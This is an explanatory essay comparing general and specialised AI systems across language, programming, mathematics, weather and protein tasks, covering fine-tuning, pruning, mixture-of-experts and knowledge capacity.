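Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think any fixed version will leave out a great deal. Their big world hypothesis is that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. According to the Canadian institute Amii's 2023 summary of one of Javed's talks, this means the agent couldn't represent the best way to act even with infinite data.

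A toy example shows why it might then help to keep learning. Suppose a program can store only one number, its forecast of a warehouse's daily orders. Orders run at 100 a day for six months and then at 200 a day for six months. A fixed forecast of 150 is wrong by 50 every day, and no other fixed forecast does better on average. A program that replaces its forecast each evening with that day's figure is wrong by 100 on the day of the change and right on all the other days. A larger program could store the whole pattern and wouldn't need to learn. Sutton and Javed claim that the real world always has more patterns than a program can store, not least because it contains many other agents.

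In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said it was strange to expect PhD-level expertise from a system whose weights never change in use. He and Javed also rejected synthetic data as a solution, arguing that a program that generates data describes a much smaller world than the real one and that people have to decide which data is any good. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. The drone could learn from its own flights, whereas synthetic data about fifty different universes wouldn't help until experts had worked out what the drone needed.

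One of the hosts objected that several newer self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that building a simulator, comparing it with real roads and correcting it takes a large team of engineers, and that many problems worth solving will never get such a team. The other host pointed out that school passes on 10,000 years of knowledge much faster than experience could. Javed agreed, and said that AI systems should learn from human culture too. He didn't object to any amount of pretraining, provided that the learning continues afterwards. Sutton expected people to copy robots that already knew a lot and let the copies keep learning. Their argument therefore supports learning on the job, but not starting with few facts.

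*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis mathematically. The agent is a program that runs inside its environment, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules. The environment has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is. The agent's goal is "interactivity", which means behaving in ways that are complex but predictable from its own past. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

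That conclusion depends heavily on the goal. In their experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues measured interactivity by how much continued learning reduces an agent's prediction errors, compared with an agent that has stopped learning. An agent that has stopped therefore scores zero by definition. A company that wants its invoices paid has a different goal, and a fixed system might meet it well.

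In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted that AI agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. But an agent can get its experience before release, as AlphaGo did, and then stay fixed. The big world argument gives more reason to think that learning on the job would be useful than to think that developers will achieve it first. Javed himself said that simply updating a model on each new example destroys much of what it already knew, and that better algorithms are needed. Developers were able to sell frozen models without solving that problem.

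### A model that has already seen the job

The ability to learn new jobs is useful only to a system that encounters jobs it doesn't already know. Patel suggested to Sutskever that pretraining may amount to the first student's 10,000 hours of practice, with no extra practice needed because the material is already in the model's training data. A model trained on nearly everything people have written, and on practice tasks from every common occupation, might rarely encounter a job that is new to it. Sutskever's fifteen-year-old would spend months learning what this model already knew.

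Let f be the share of work that is new to the well-read model. Suppose that a learner with few facts does worse than this model by an amount a on familiar work, and better by an amount b on new work. The learner comes out ahead overall if

- f × b > (1 − f) × a.

If b is ten times a, the learner does better overall when new work makes up more than one eleventh of the total, or about 9%. As the learner gains experience, a shrinks and that threshold falls. Javed would be happy for the learner to start with as much knowledge as its rival. In that case a is zero, and any new work favours the learner unless the learning is expensive or damages what it already knew.

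Reading makes f smaller. In the warehouse example, a frozen program that could look up yesterday's orders would forecast as well as the one that kept changing its stored number. One of Sequoia Capital's hosts suggested a similar division, with common skills in the weights and personal details in the context. Javed thought context was useful but the weights still had to change. He mentioned people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. A note telling them to watch their feet wouldn't have been enough. A general learner has its clearest advantage in work like this, where nobody can write the skill down.

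Fixed models may also cope with the world better than Sutton and Javed believe. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts their hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. If they are, an agent could train in a simulator that a network had learned from data, then work in the real world with no further training. Sutton and Javed answer that the world grows more complex as computers grow more powerful, so simulators never catch up. Even an excellent general model of reality wouldn't include what a particular client decided this morning, although the client could supply that information in an email.

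Training on nearly everything might produce a general learner. Gwern argues that networks trained on many tasks build up useful expectations about what new tasks will be like, and so need far fewer examples to learn the next one. If so, developers who try to build in as much knowledge as possible would also get a system that learns faster. Such a system would score lower on Chollet's formula because of its built-in knowledge, but it could still learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples, which is what an employer would want.

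## Do specialised systems outperform general ones?

A fair test of specialisation compares a model with a copy trained further for a single job, giving both the same tools and computing budget. When developers publish tests like this, the specialised copy tends to win. But buyers usually want to know whether the best specialised system on sale beats the best general one. In language, programming and mathematics, it increasingly has not, because the next general model tends to overtake a specialised version of the last one. Specialised systems are still ahead in hurricane forecasting and protein structure prediction.

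### Language, finance and medicine

In 2020, Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned systems on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight tests of language understanding. With 32 examples of each task in its context, GPT-3 scored 71.8, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. GPT-3 also scored higher than Lewis and colleagues' specialised question-answering system on TriviaQA (71.2% to 68%), but much lower on a set of real Google searches (29.9% to 44.5%). Unlike GPT-3, the specialised system could consult Wikipedia.

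Bloomberg, the financial data company, then tried specialisation on a much larger scale. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters that Bloomberg trained on 569 billion tokens, about half of them from financial documents. On 5 public and 12 internal financial tasks, the model generally beat the open general-purpose models the researchers ran. They didn't run GPT-3 themselves, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only about two weeks before their paper appeared.

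*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT on several of the public tasks. GPT-4 did better at judging the sentiment of financial news and at answering questions that require arithmetic on company reports. Small models fine-tuned for a single task still beat both at some jobs, such as picking out the names of people and companies. The results show that a large enough general model can make up for having little financial training data. They don't show that such data is useless, because GPT-4 was probably a far larger model than BloombergGPT.

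Google made Med-PaLM 2, a specialised medical system, by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) describes an attempt to beat it with GPT-4 by changing only the model's input text. For each exam question, a method called Medprompt finds similar practice questions and adds them to the context, along with worked reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. GPT-4 then reasons step by step through the new question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and Medprompt takes the most common answer.

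With the Medprompt prompting techniques, GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised system on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. It also came first on all nine sets of medical questions in the comparison. But GPT-4 may already have been a better model than PaLM 2, on which the specialised system was built. GPT-4 also had medical practice questions to read, so the comparison was partly between putting such material in the context and putting it in the weights. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), OpenAI's newer general model o1-preview did better without Medprompt than GPT-4 did with it.

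### Competitive programming

OpenAI has published a cleaner comparison, between its own models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) starts with o1, a general model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. To enter the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI trained o1 further on hard programming problems and called the result o1-ioi.

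Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. Software then ran them on 256 test inputs, which the model had helped write, and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

OpenAI measured the effect of each step on Codeforces, a contest website that rates programmers much as chess federations rate players.

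| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3, early version | 2724 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, about three quarters of which came from the selection procedure. o3, a later general model, scored 510 points higher than the specialised system without any human-designed contest procedure.

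Results at the olympiad were similar. Under contest rules, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 395.64, above the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal. For o3, the researchers generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check its work by writing a slow, simple program that was easy to get right and comparing that program's answers with those of its fast one.

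The experiment shows that a later general model can make months of specialised engineering unnecessary, although o3's skill, like AlphaGo's, was still built in. It doesn't show that general training beats specialised training with the same resources, because OpenAI gave o3 more training than o1-ioi, and the version tested on the olympiad problems was trained on newer data, although none from after the contest. OpenAI also didn't report how well o3 performs when specialised in the same way as o1-ioi.

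Specialised procedures still help weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems using gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights anyone can download. They had the model generate many programs, then grouped the programs by behaviour and ranked the groups, much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi.

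Specialising a stronger model can help too. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* compares GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, with the general GPT-5.5 on questions about real laboratory procedures. GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. For a laboratory choosing between the two, the specialised model is the better choice, at least until a better general model comes out.

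### Mathematics

In 2024, Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. Together, the systems solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours.

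A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each tried a general reasoning model on the 2025 problems. The models read the problems in English and wrote proofs in ordinary prose within the contestants' time limit. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Google DeepMind's model was somewhat specialised, because the company had given it a collection of good solutions and some hints on olympiad problems.

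The 2025 general models should also be compared with specialised systems from the same year, not only with those of 2024. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems. The two approaches therefore roughly tied on the same exam, but the general models could also do many other things.

By November 2026, a general model was doing the kind of work that AlphaProof had specialised in. Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means it rewrote the proof in a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians had started on the same task in 2024 and expected it to take years. A specialised program still checks that each step of a formal proof is valid, but it isn't an AI system and doesn't need to find the proof.

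### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters long used different kinds of model to predict a hurricane's path and its strength. Air currents that span the globe steer a storm, so coarse global models predicted its path best. Its strength depends on small-scale processes around its centre, so forecasters used detailed local models to predict it.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a neural network that predicts both the track and the intensity of a storm. The developers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 historical storms. Its three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day ones. WeatherNext is specialised compared with a chatbot, but it is broad for a weather model, and it beat models that each predicted only track or only intensity.

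Google DeepMind's model has also done well at forecasting storms in real time. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported results for the 2026 season up to 6 September. At five days, the model's error in predicting a storm's path was up to 30% smaller than that of the official forecasts from the US National Hurricane Center. It predicted strength as well as the centre did, though the best results for strength came from a method that combines several models and continually corrects their biases. In October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the western Florida Panhandle. According to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Google DeepMind's model had predicted a path towards that area from the start, while conventional models had first predicted one towards Louisiana.

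These comparisons include other weather models and human forecasters, but no general language model. One possible reason is that a global forecast involves too much data to fit in a language model's context. WeatherNext divides the world into about 650,000 squares of 28 by 28 kilometres, and a forecast needs temperature, wind and other quantities for each square, at many heights. Even one temperature reading per square might not fit in GPT-6 Astra's context of about a million tokens, because a number often takes more than one token.

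### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, which resembles text more than weather data does. AlphaFold, another specialised system from Google DeepMind, predicts the positions of the protein's atoms from that string.

General models can now predict some of a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence alone. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, tested three current models without tools. For twelve proteins with no close match among structures released before June 2026, the models had to say whether each amino acid belonged to a helix, a strand or neither. They were right 69 to 76% of the time, while always giving the same answer would be right at most 57% of the time. The models also had to name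 pairs of amino acids that are far apart in the chain but close together in the folded protein. Between 19 and 37% of the pairs they named were right, compared with 2% by chance.

The same researchers checked whether the models were reading the sequence or only recognising the protein's family. They changed a single amino acid that an enzyme needs to work, and in other copies they made the same type of change at a position with no known function. Claude Fable 5.2 classified as active only 3 of the 58 enzymes with the important change and all 58 with the other change. The older Claude Opus 4.6 barely distinguished the two groups, but it ran at a lower effort setting.

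This is impressive, but much less than a full structure. Mungall and Joachimiak didn't run AlphaFold on their proteins, so there is no direct comparison. In OpenAI's own protein research, predicting whole structures from sequence is also a weak spot for its general models, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). Other organisations keep building specialised predictors. The research institute Biohub released one in May 2026, along with a map of 1.1 billion predicted structures, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026).

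A more direct comparison comes from predicting how mutations affect a protein. Mungall and Joachimiak describe a benchmark called PG-LLM, in which 13 general models ranked protein variants in 276 tasks. The best of them beat most specialised predictors that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialised system. Specialised systems are still improving. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) presents one that raised the record on ProteinGym, the main collection of such tasks, from 0.518 to 0.556, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

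Protein design is a mixed case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that the company's general models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional shapes for small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied amino-acid sequences to match the shapes and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, and more than half of those 35 were for a single target.

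The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein design model, reported an experimental success rate of 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). This figure and GPT-6's come from separate experiments, so they are only a rough guide to which method is better.

The general models mostly did better than the specialised ones in computer tests. In one test, models had to design a protein around a fixed piece. An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion, though GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 also scored 93% at predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein, against 50% for the specialised model DiffDock-L. oaoage warns that models may have memorised some of the test material. RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and has newer successors, so beating it doesn't show that a general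 model is better than the best specialised ones.

### What separates the fields

| Field | Main form of the data | How people check an answer | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | Text | Run the program, in seconds | General |
| Mathematics | Text | Proof checker or expert reader | General |
| Medical exams | Text | Answer key | General |
| Hurricane paths | Grids of measurements | Wait a few days | Specialised |
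| Protein structure | Sequences and 3D coordinates | Laboratory measurement | Specialised |
| Protein design | Sequences and 3D coordinates | Make the protein and test it | Mixed |

The form of the data explains most of this pattern. General models train largely on text and code, and programs, proofs and exam answers are all text. What the models learn from one kind of text may also help with another. But text contains very little of some other kinds of data, such as the state of the atmosphere at 28-kilometre intervals.

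Being able to check answers easily helps whichever kind of system has suitable training data, so it doesn't by itself determine which performs better. Automatic checking greatly helped o3, a general model, because OpenAI could train it on its own successes and failures. Weather forecasts are also easy to check, because a developer can have a model predict a past storm without showing it the outcome and score the result at once. But in weather, specialised systems have had the suitable data. Protein designs are harder to check for both kinds of system, because a real test requires making the molecule.

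A specialised system needs plenty of task data, which is why Ngo doubted that anyone could train an AI directly to be a chief executive. But plenty of data doesn't keep a specialised system ahead if developers of general systems can use it too. For example, there are huge numbers of programming problems, and OpenAI could train o3 on as many as it liked. Specialised systems have a lasting advantage where there is a lot of data that general models don't train on or can't easily take in.

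That advantage may shrink as developers train general models on more kinds of data. *AMix-2* (2026) describes a single model that learns from text and protein sequences together, replacing separate models for each protein task. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model trained specially on proteins, and the company has since reported protein designs from its general models. Proteins are probably easier for a general model to learn than weather, because protein sequences are short and already written in letters.

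### General models that run specialised tools

In a hybrid arrangement, a general model plans the work, calls a specialised system for the steps it does badly, and interprets the results. To forecast a hurricane, for example, it could run WeatherNext, whose weights Google DeepMind has released.

Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, tested a hybrid of general and specialised systems on protein design at Anthropic. Two general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, received the names of 16 target proteins, a computing budget and a protocol of about 16,000 words. The protocol described how an expert runs such a project but didn't specify where on a target to aim or what to build. Over 24 to 48 hours, Claude read about each target, chose where a new protein should attach, and installed and ran specialised design software. Other specialised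 models predicted which candidates would bind, and Claude returned 30 ranked designs per target in each run.

Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins. One target gave no usable measurements. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and Claude had at least one success on 14 of those targets. That rate is much higher than in OpenAI's experiment, but the targets and tests were different, so the comparison doesn't establish how much the specialised tools contributed.

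For one target, a protein called RBX1, Claude's designs can be compared with those of other designers. In a recent open competition to design proteins that bind to RBX1, 9 of 245 new designs worked, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. Claude's best design also bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winner when a laboratory measured both on the same plate. Anthropic had given Claude a detailed protocol and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, which not every entrant will have had. Even so, running the tools well seems to matter, and a general model can run them well.

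But Claude still relied on specialised tools. Ten programs generated the shapes, and a single program, SolubleMPNN, wrote the sequences for 1,133 of the 1,315 designs whose origins Anthropic recorded. Some hybrids connect the general and specialised models more closely. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* feeds a specialised protein model's internal numbers directly into a general language model, which then explains what the protein probably does.

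Drexler could fairly claim the hybrid as an example of his AI services model, since it consists of task-focused parts that a coordinator combines. But it counts against the forecast that task-specific systems will do most of the work. Before this, a company that wanted a new binding protein paid mostly for expert judgement and days of software setup, and Claude supplied both. The same model can also write contracts or correct code, with other tools or none. If most jobs come to be done this way, the general forecast is right about the range of work one system can do, even though specialised programs do some essential steps. Hurricane forecasting is different because people want the prediction itself, and WeatherNext would still produce that if a language model were added to explain it.

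The hybrid also combines SolubleMPNN's built-in knowledge with knowledge that Claude gained by reading. Claude got much of its method for these projects from the protocol and the papers supplied with it. Reading them didn't change Claude's weights, so it would need the same protocol again for the next target.

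## Can a strong specialised system be built without a general one?

A strong specialised system can be built without a general one if the task has enough data of its own. AlphaFold and WeatherNext lead their fields, and neither started as a language model. But Med-PaLM 2, which specialises in medicine, and o1-ioi, which specialises in programming contests, were general models that their developers trained further. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, describe this as the usual pattern, in which the best models for mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. They ran experiments to test whether some narrow skills require broad training.

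### Skills that depend on simpler skills

Michaud and colleagues invented a task in which one skill builds on others. A network receives 64 random bits (ones and zeros) and has to output whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. It has to learn which positions count. Four more bits act as switches, each selecting its own four positions. With one switch on, the network has to check 4 positions, and with all four on, it has to check 16.

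The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one, which made up a fifth of the examples. Of these networks, 27 learned the combined task, usually within 200 million examples. Another 40 networks were trained only on the combined task, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples.

The combined task is so hard because finding only some of the 16 positions doesn't improve the network's guesses. Even a network that has found 15 is right only half the time, so training gives it almost no sign that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose the 4 needed for each small check. A network that can already do the four small checks only has to combine their answers.

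Networks with two layers of neurons learned faster than networks with one. This fits this explanation, because the second layer can combine the first layer's outputs. But 19 of 40 single-layer networks also learned the combined task from the mixture, so broad training must also help in some other way.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on text. The "broad" training also consisted entirely of parts of the target skill, so it wasn't very broad. The experiment therefore shows that a developer may have to teach a job's prerequisites, which is much less than teaching everything. But nobody has a list of the prerequisites for, say, contract law. Cyc's staff spent decades trying to write down what an encyclopedia's readers already know. Training on nearly all available text covers most prerequisites without anyone having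 to identify them.

### Jobs with few examples

Broad training also helps when a job has too little data, as in translation. In 2019, Google had billions of translated sentences for languages such as French and German, but only tens of thousands for Yoruba, Sindhi and Hawaiian. *Exploring Massively Multilingual, Massive Neural Machine Translation* (Bapna and Firat, 2019) describes a single model that Google trained on 103 languages at once. It had about the same capacity as a model trained on one language pair, but scored an average of 5 BLEU points higher on more than 30 of the data-poor languages. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale that runs to 100.

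Quality in the data-rich languages fell as Google added more languages with less data, so the researchers made the model bigger. A version with over 6 billion parameters gained another 5 points on average across all languages.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured both effects in 774 training runs. If a model with N parameters trains equally on K languages, with D tokens of text in each, its prediction error in one language is roughly

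- error = E + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^α + B × K^−0.04 ÷ D^β,

where E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs. The exponent 0.11 is positive because more languages compete for the same parameters. The exponent −0.04 is negative because each language then needs slightly less text of its own. To cover four times as many languages equally well, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less per language.

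Transfer was strongest between languages that share a script and a family, such as Spanish and Portuguese. When Longpre and colleagues compared languages in pairs, Urdu and Pashto needed more text of their own, whatever the partner language. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained over 10,000 very small models. They found that adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped performance in a data-poor language as much as adding up to 33% more of its own text, but performance in data-rich languages consistently got worse.

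A developer with enough data may therefore do better by training a model from scratch. Longpre and colleagues trained single-language models both from scratch and by fine-tuning a multilingual model. The fine-tuned model was ahead at first, but the one trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The upper figure is nearly as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. Bloomberg had roughly that much financial text, but few companies do. The crossover also comes later for larger models, and starting from a better general model would presumably delay it further.

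### Four ways to derive a specialised system

| Method | What the developer needs | What the product keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Access to the weights, or a provider that offers the service; examples of the job | The general model's size and most of its range | Some skill at other tasks |
| Added modules | The same, with less memory for training | The general model, unchanged underneath | Room for very large changes |
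| Distillation | A larger model's outputs on plenty of text; computing power to train a new network | Whatever those outputs teach | Most of what the text doesn't cover |
| Pruning | The weights; data for retraining | Most of the chosen skill, in a smaller network | Other skills, but not reliably |

Fine-tuning can produce specialists that beat much larger general models. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta continued the pretraining of its general model Llama 3 on text in many more languages and then trained it to translate. The resulting models translate from about 1,600 languages. With 1 to 8 billion parameters, they matched or beat a general model with 70 billion. General models could often understand a rare language because of what they had learned from other languages, but they frequently couldn't write in it. Filling the gaps required training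 data in the rare language itself.

Fine-tuning a model to improve one skill usually damages others. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) attributes this to skills sharing a network's internal features. For example, a change that improves contract review also shifts features that other tasks use. The theory implies that no subset of the weights contains one skill alone. Narrow fine-tuning can even change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, which matters for oversight.

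Added modules avoid the damage by leaving the original weights unchanged. In LoRA, a common version, each large grid of weights W gets a correction that is the product of two thin grids, B and A, so for an input x the model computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Thin grids with a width of 8 hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many, and training changes only these. A developer can remove the module to restore the original model. But the module can't work alone, so every product made this way still runs on a complete general model.

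Distillation and pruning can both produce a smaller system from a larger one. In distillation, a new network learns to match the probabilities that a larger model assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the correct token alone. In pruning, a developer estimates how much each neuron matters for the job, removes those that matter least and retrains the rest.

Michaud and colleagues compared pruning and distillation with training from scratch. In one experiment, the target was a small network that could recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. The general network, which recognised all ten digits, had two layers of 1,200 neurons. For a given size, pruned versions of it reached the target with less data than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch. Only pruning consistently reached the target with fewer than 25 neurons.

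The second experiment used Python code. The researchers pruned a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters, and also trained new networks, some from scratch and some by distillation from a Llama with 8 billion parameters. For the same final size and amount of data, pruning did substantially better than either alternative. The comparison doesn't count the computation used to train Llama, and the researchers didn't tune the settings for each method. The result is good evidence for a developer who already has a general model, but little help in deciding whether to train one.

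### Why a skill is hard to cut out

Pruning a network down to one skill would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of odd-or-even tasks, then tried to keep only the first by removing as many neurons as they could without permanently losing it. A little retraining often brought back some of the second family. How much the two overlapped in the network depended heavily on the random numbers training started from. Extra training with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero did separate them, but these networks were tiny.

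In Llama, choosing carefully which neurons to remove hardly mattered once the model was retrained. The researchers removed half the neurons in certain layers, along with a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. In one copy, they removed the parts that seemed least important for Python, and in another they removed parts at random. The first copy did better initially, but after retraining its prediction error was about 1.3, the same as the original model's, and the random copy's was 1.301. Llama apparently had no "Python region" to preserve, or at least their fairly simple method couldn't find one. They didn't test what else the pruned models could still do.

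*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to show the opposite. It reports that some abilities depend on a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, and that disabling those heads removes the ability. The two findings can both be true, because a developer can remove a skill by finding just one essential part of it but needs all the parts to extract it.

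### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models contain components called experts, a name that suggests the models are collections of specialists. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) interprets the models this way, and argues that they only seem general and perform best by specialising internally.

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks, called experts, where an ordinary model has one larger network. For each token, a router gives every expert a score. The layer runs only the top scorers, perhaps 8 out of 128, and adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores. The next token, or the same token one layer later, may go to quite different experts. This design lets the model store a lot in its weights while using only a fraction of them for each token. It does not assign experts to subjects such as law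 or medicine.

Experts don't divide up by subject in practice either. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts three models used for exam questions in nine domains, including mathematics, law and biology. When they compared the most-used experts in two domains, about 87% of those on either list were on both. That figure could be too high, because they mostly recorded the routing at the last token of each question, where multiple-choice questions on all subjects may look alike.

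In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied what sends a token to a particular expert in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they found the 20 features of the text that best predicted its use, and they sorted all the features into about 50 topics. An expert's features covered 11 topics on average, compared with one for a true specialist and about 17 for features chosen at random.

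Training tends to produce experts that each handle a mix of subjects. Developers usually penalise a router that overuses some experts, so that the others get used too. If a batch of training text is mostly about medicine, the router has to spread medical tokens over all the experts to avoid the penalty. Subjects that rarely appear together can also share an expert without interfering with each other.

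Mixture-of-experts language models do have some specialised parts, at a finer scale than whole experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified the most important 6.25% of neurons for each of several kinds of text, such as code and medicine. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24%. But the neurons for one kind of text were scattered across experts that also handled other kinds.

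A developer therefore can't get a medical model by keeping only the "medical experts" from a standard model. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried this by keeping the 32 of a standard model's 128 experts that were most relevant to each subject. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points, and fine-tuning didn't restore it. They then trained a new model, EMO, with the added rule that all the tokens in a document had to use experts from the same limited pool. Since most documents stick to one subject, groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as health or politics. Keeping 32 experts lowered EMO's accuracy by only about 1 point, and keeping 16 lowered it by about 3.

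EMO's groups of experts also matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch. The complete model did about as well as the standard one on a broad exam but slightly worse on mathematical word problems (12.0% against 13.9%). EMO has only 14 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works for frontier models. If it does, one training run could produce many specialised systems.

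### Many products, few general models

The forecast of many specialised systems could therefore come true in a form that Lenat and Drexler didn't expect. Suppose thousands of fine-tuned or pruned models do most of AI's paid work, and each clearly beats the general model at its job. By the test set out earlier, the specialised forecast would be right about range. But all of those models might be derived from five or six general ones, and their developers would have to derive them again whenever a better general model came out. General systems would still have come first, as Ngo expected.

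Strong specialised systems for weather and protein structure can be built without a general model, and a company with hundreds of billions of tokens about its own subject might also manage without one. But for most office work, data on the job itself is scarce and the background knowledge it requires is hard to list, so a specialised product will probably start from a general model.

How small a strong specialised system can be depends on where a general model's ability comes from, which nobody has settled. Michaud and colleagues contrast two possibilities. A general model might be a large collection of separate skills, in which case a developer should eventually be able to transfer the few that a job needs into a much smaller network. Or its ability might come from a single method of thinking that it applies to everything. A strong specialist would then need that whole method and could leave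 out little except facts, if facts and reasoning can be separated at all.

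## How is knowledge stored in a model, and can it be separated from reasoning?

If most of a model's weights store facts, and the model can reason without those facts, a developer could in principle remove them, let the model look things up, and get a much smaller system that reasons just as well. Researchers can now estimate how much capacity facts require, but they have only begun to test how removing facts affects reasoning.

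### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models only on made-up biographies, because nobody can count the facts in real text or say how often a model has seen each one. Their software generated profiles of up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun picked at random from fixed lists. It then turned each profile into a six-sentence biography, with 50 possible wordings for each sentence.

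They counted knowledge in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, and picking one of n equally likely answers takes log₂ n bits. The list of employers had 263 entries, so specifying a person's employer takes about 8 bits. A birth date takes about 16, because there were 67,200 possible dates. A person's details total 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

A model can also half-know something, and the count allows for that. For each detail,

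- bits stored = log₂(number of possible answers) + log₂(probability the model gives to the true answer).

A model that has learned nothing about Anya Forger, one of the invented people, gives her true employer a probability of 1 in 263, so the formula comes to zero. If it gives her true employer a probability of one half, it has stored 7 of the 8 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the stored bits for all the invented people, included a few bits for each name, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

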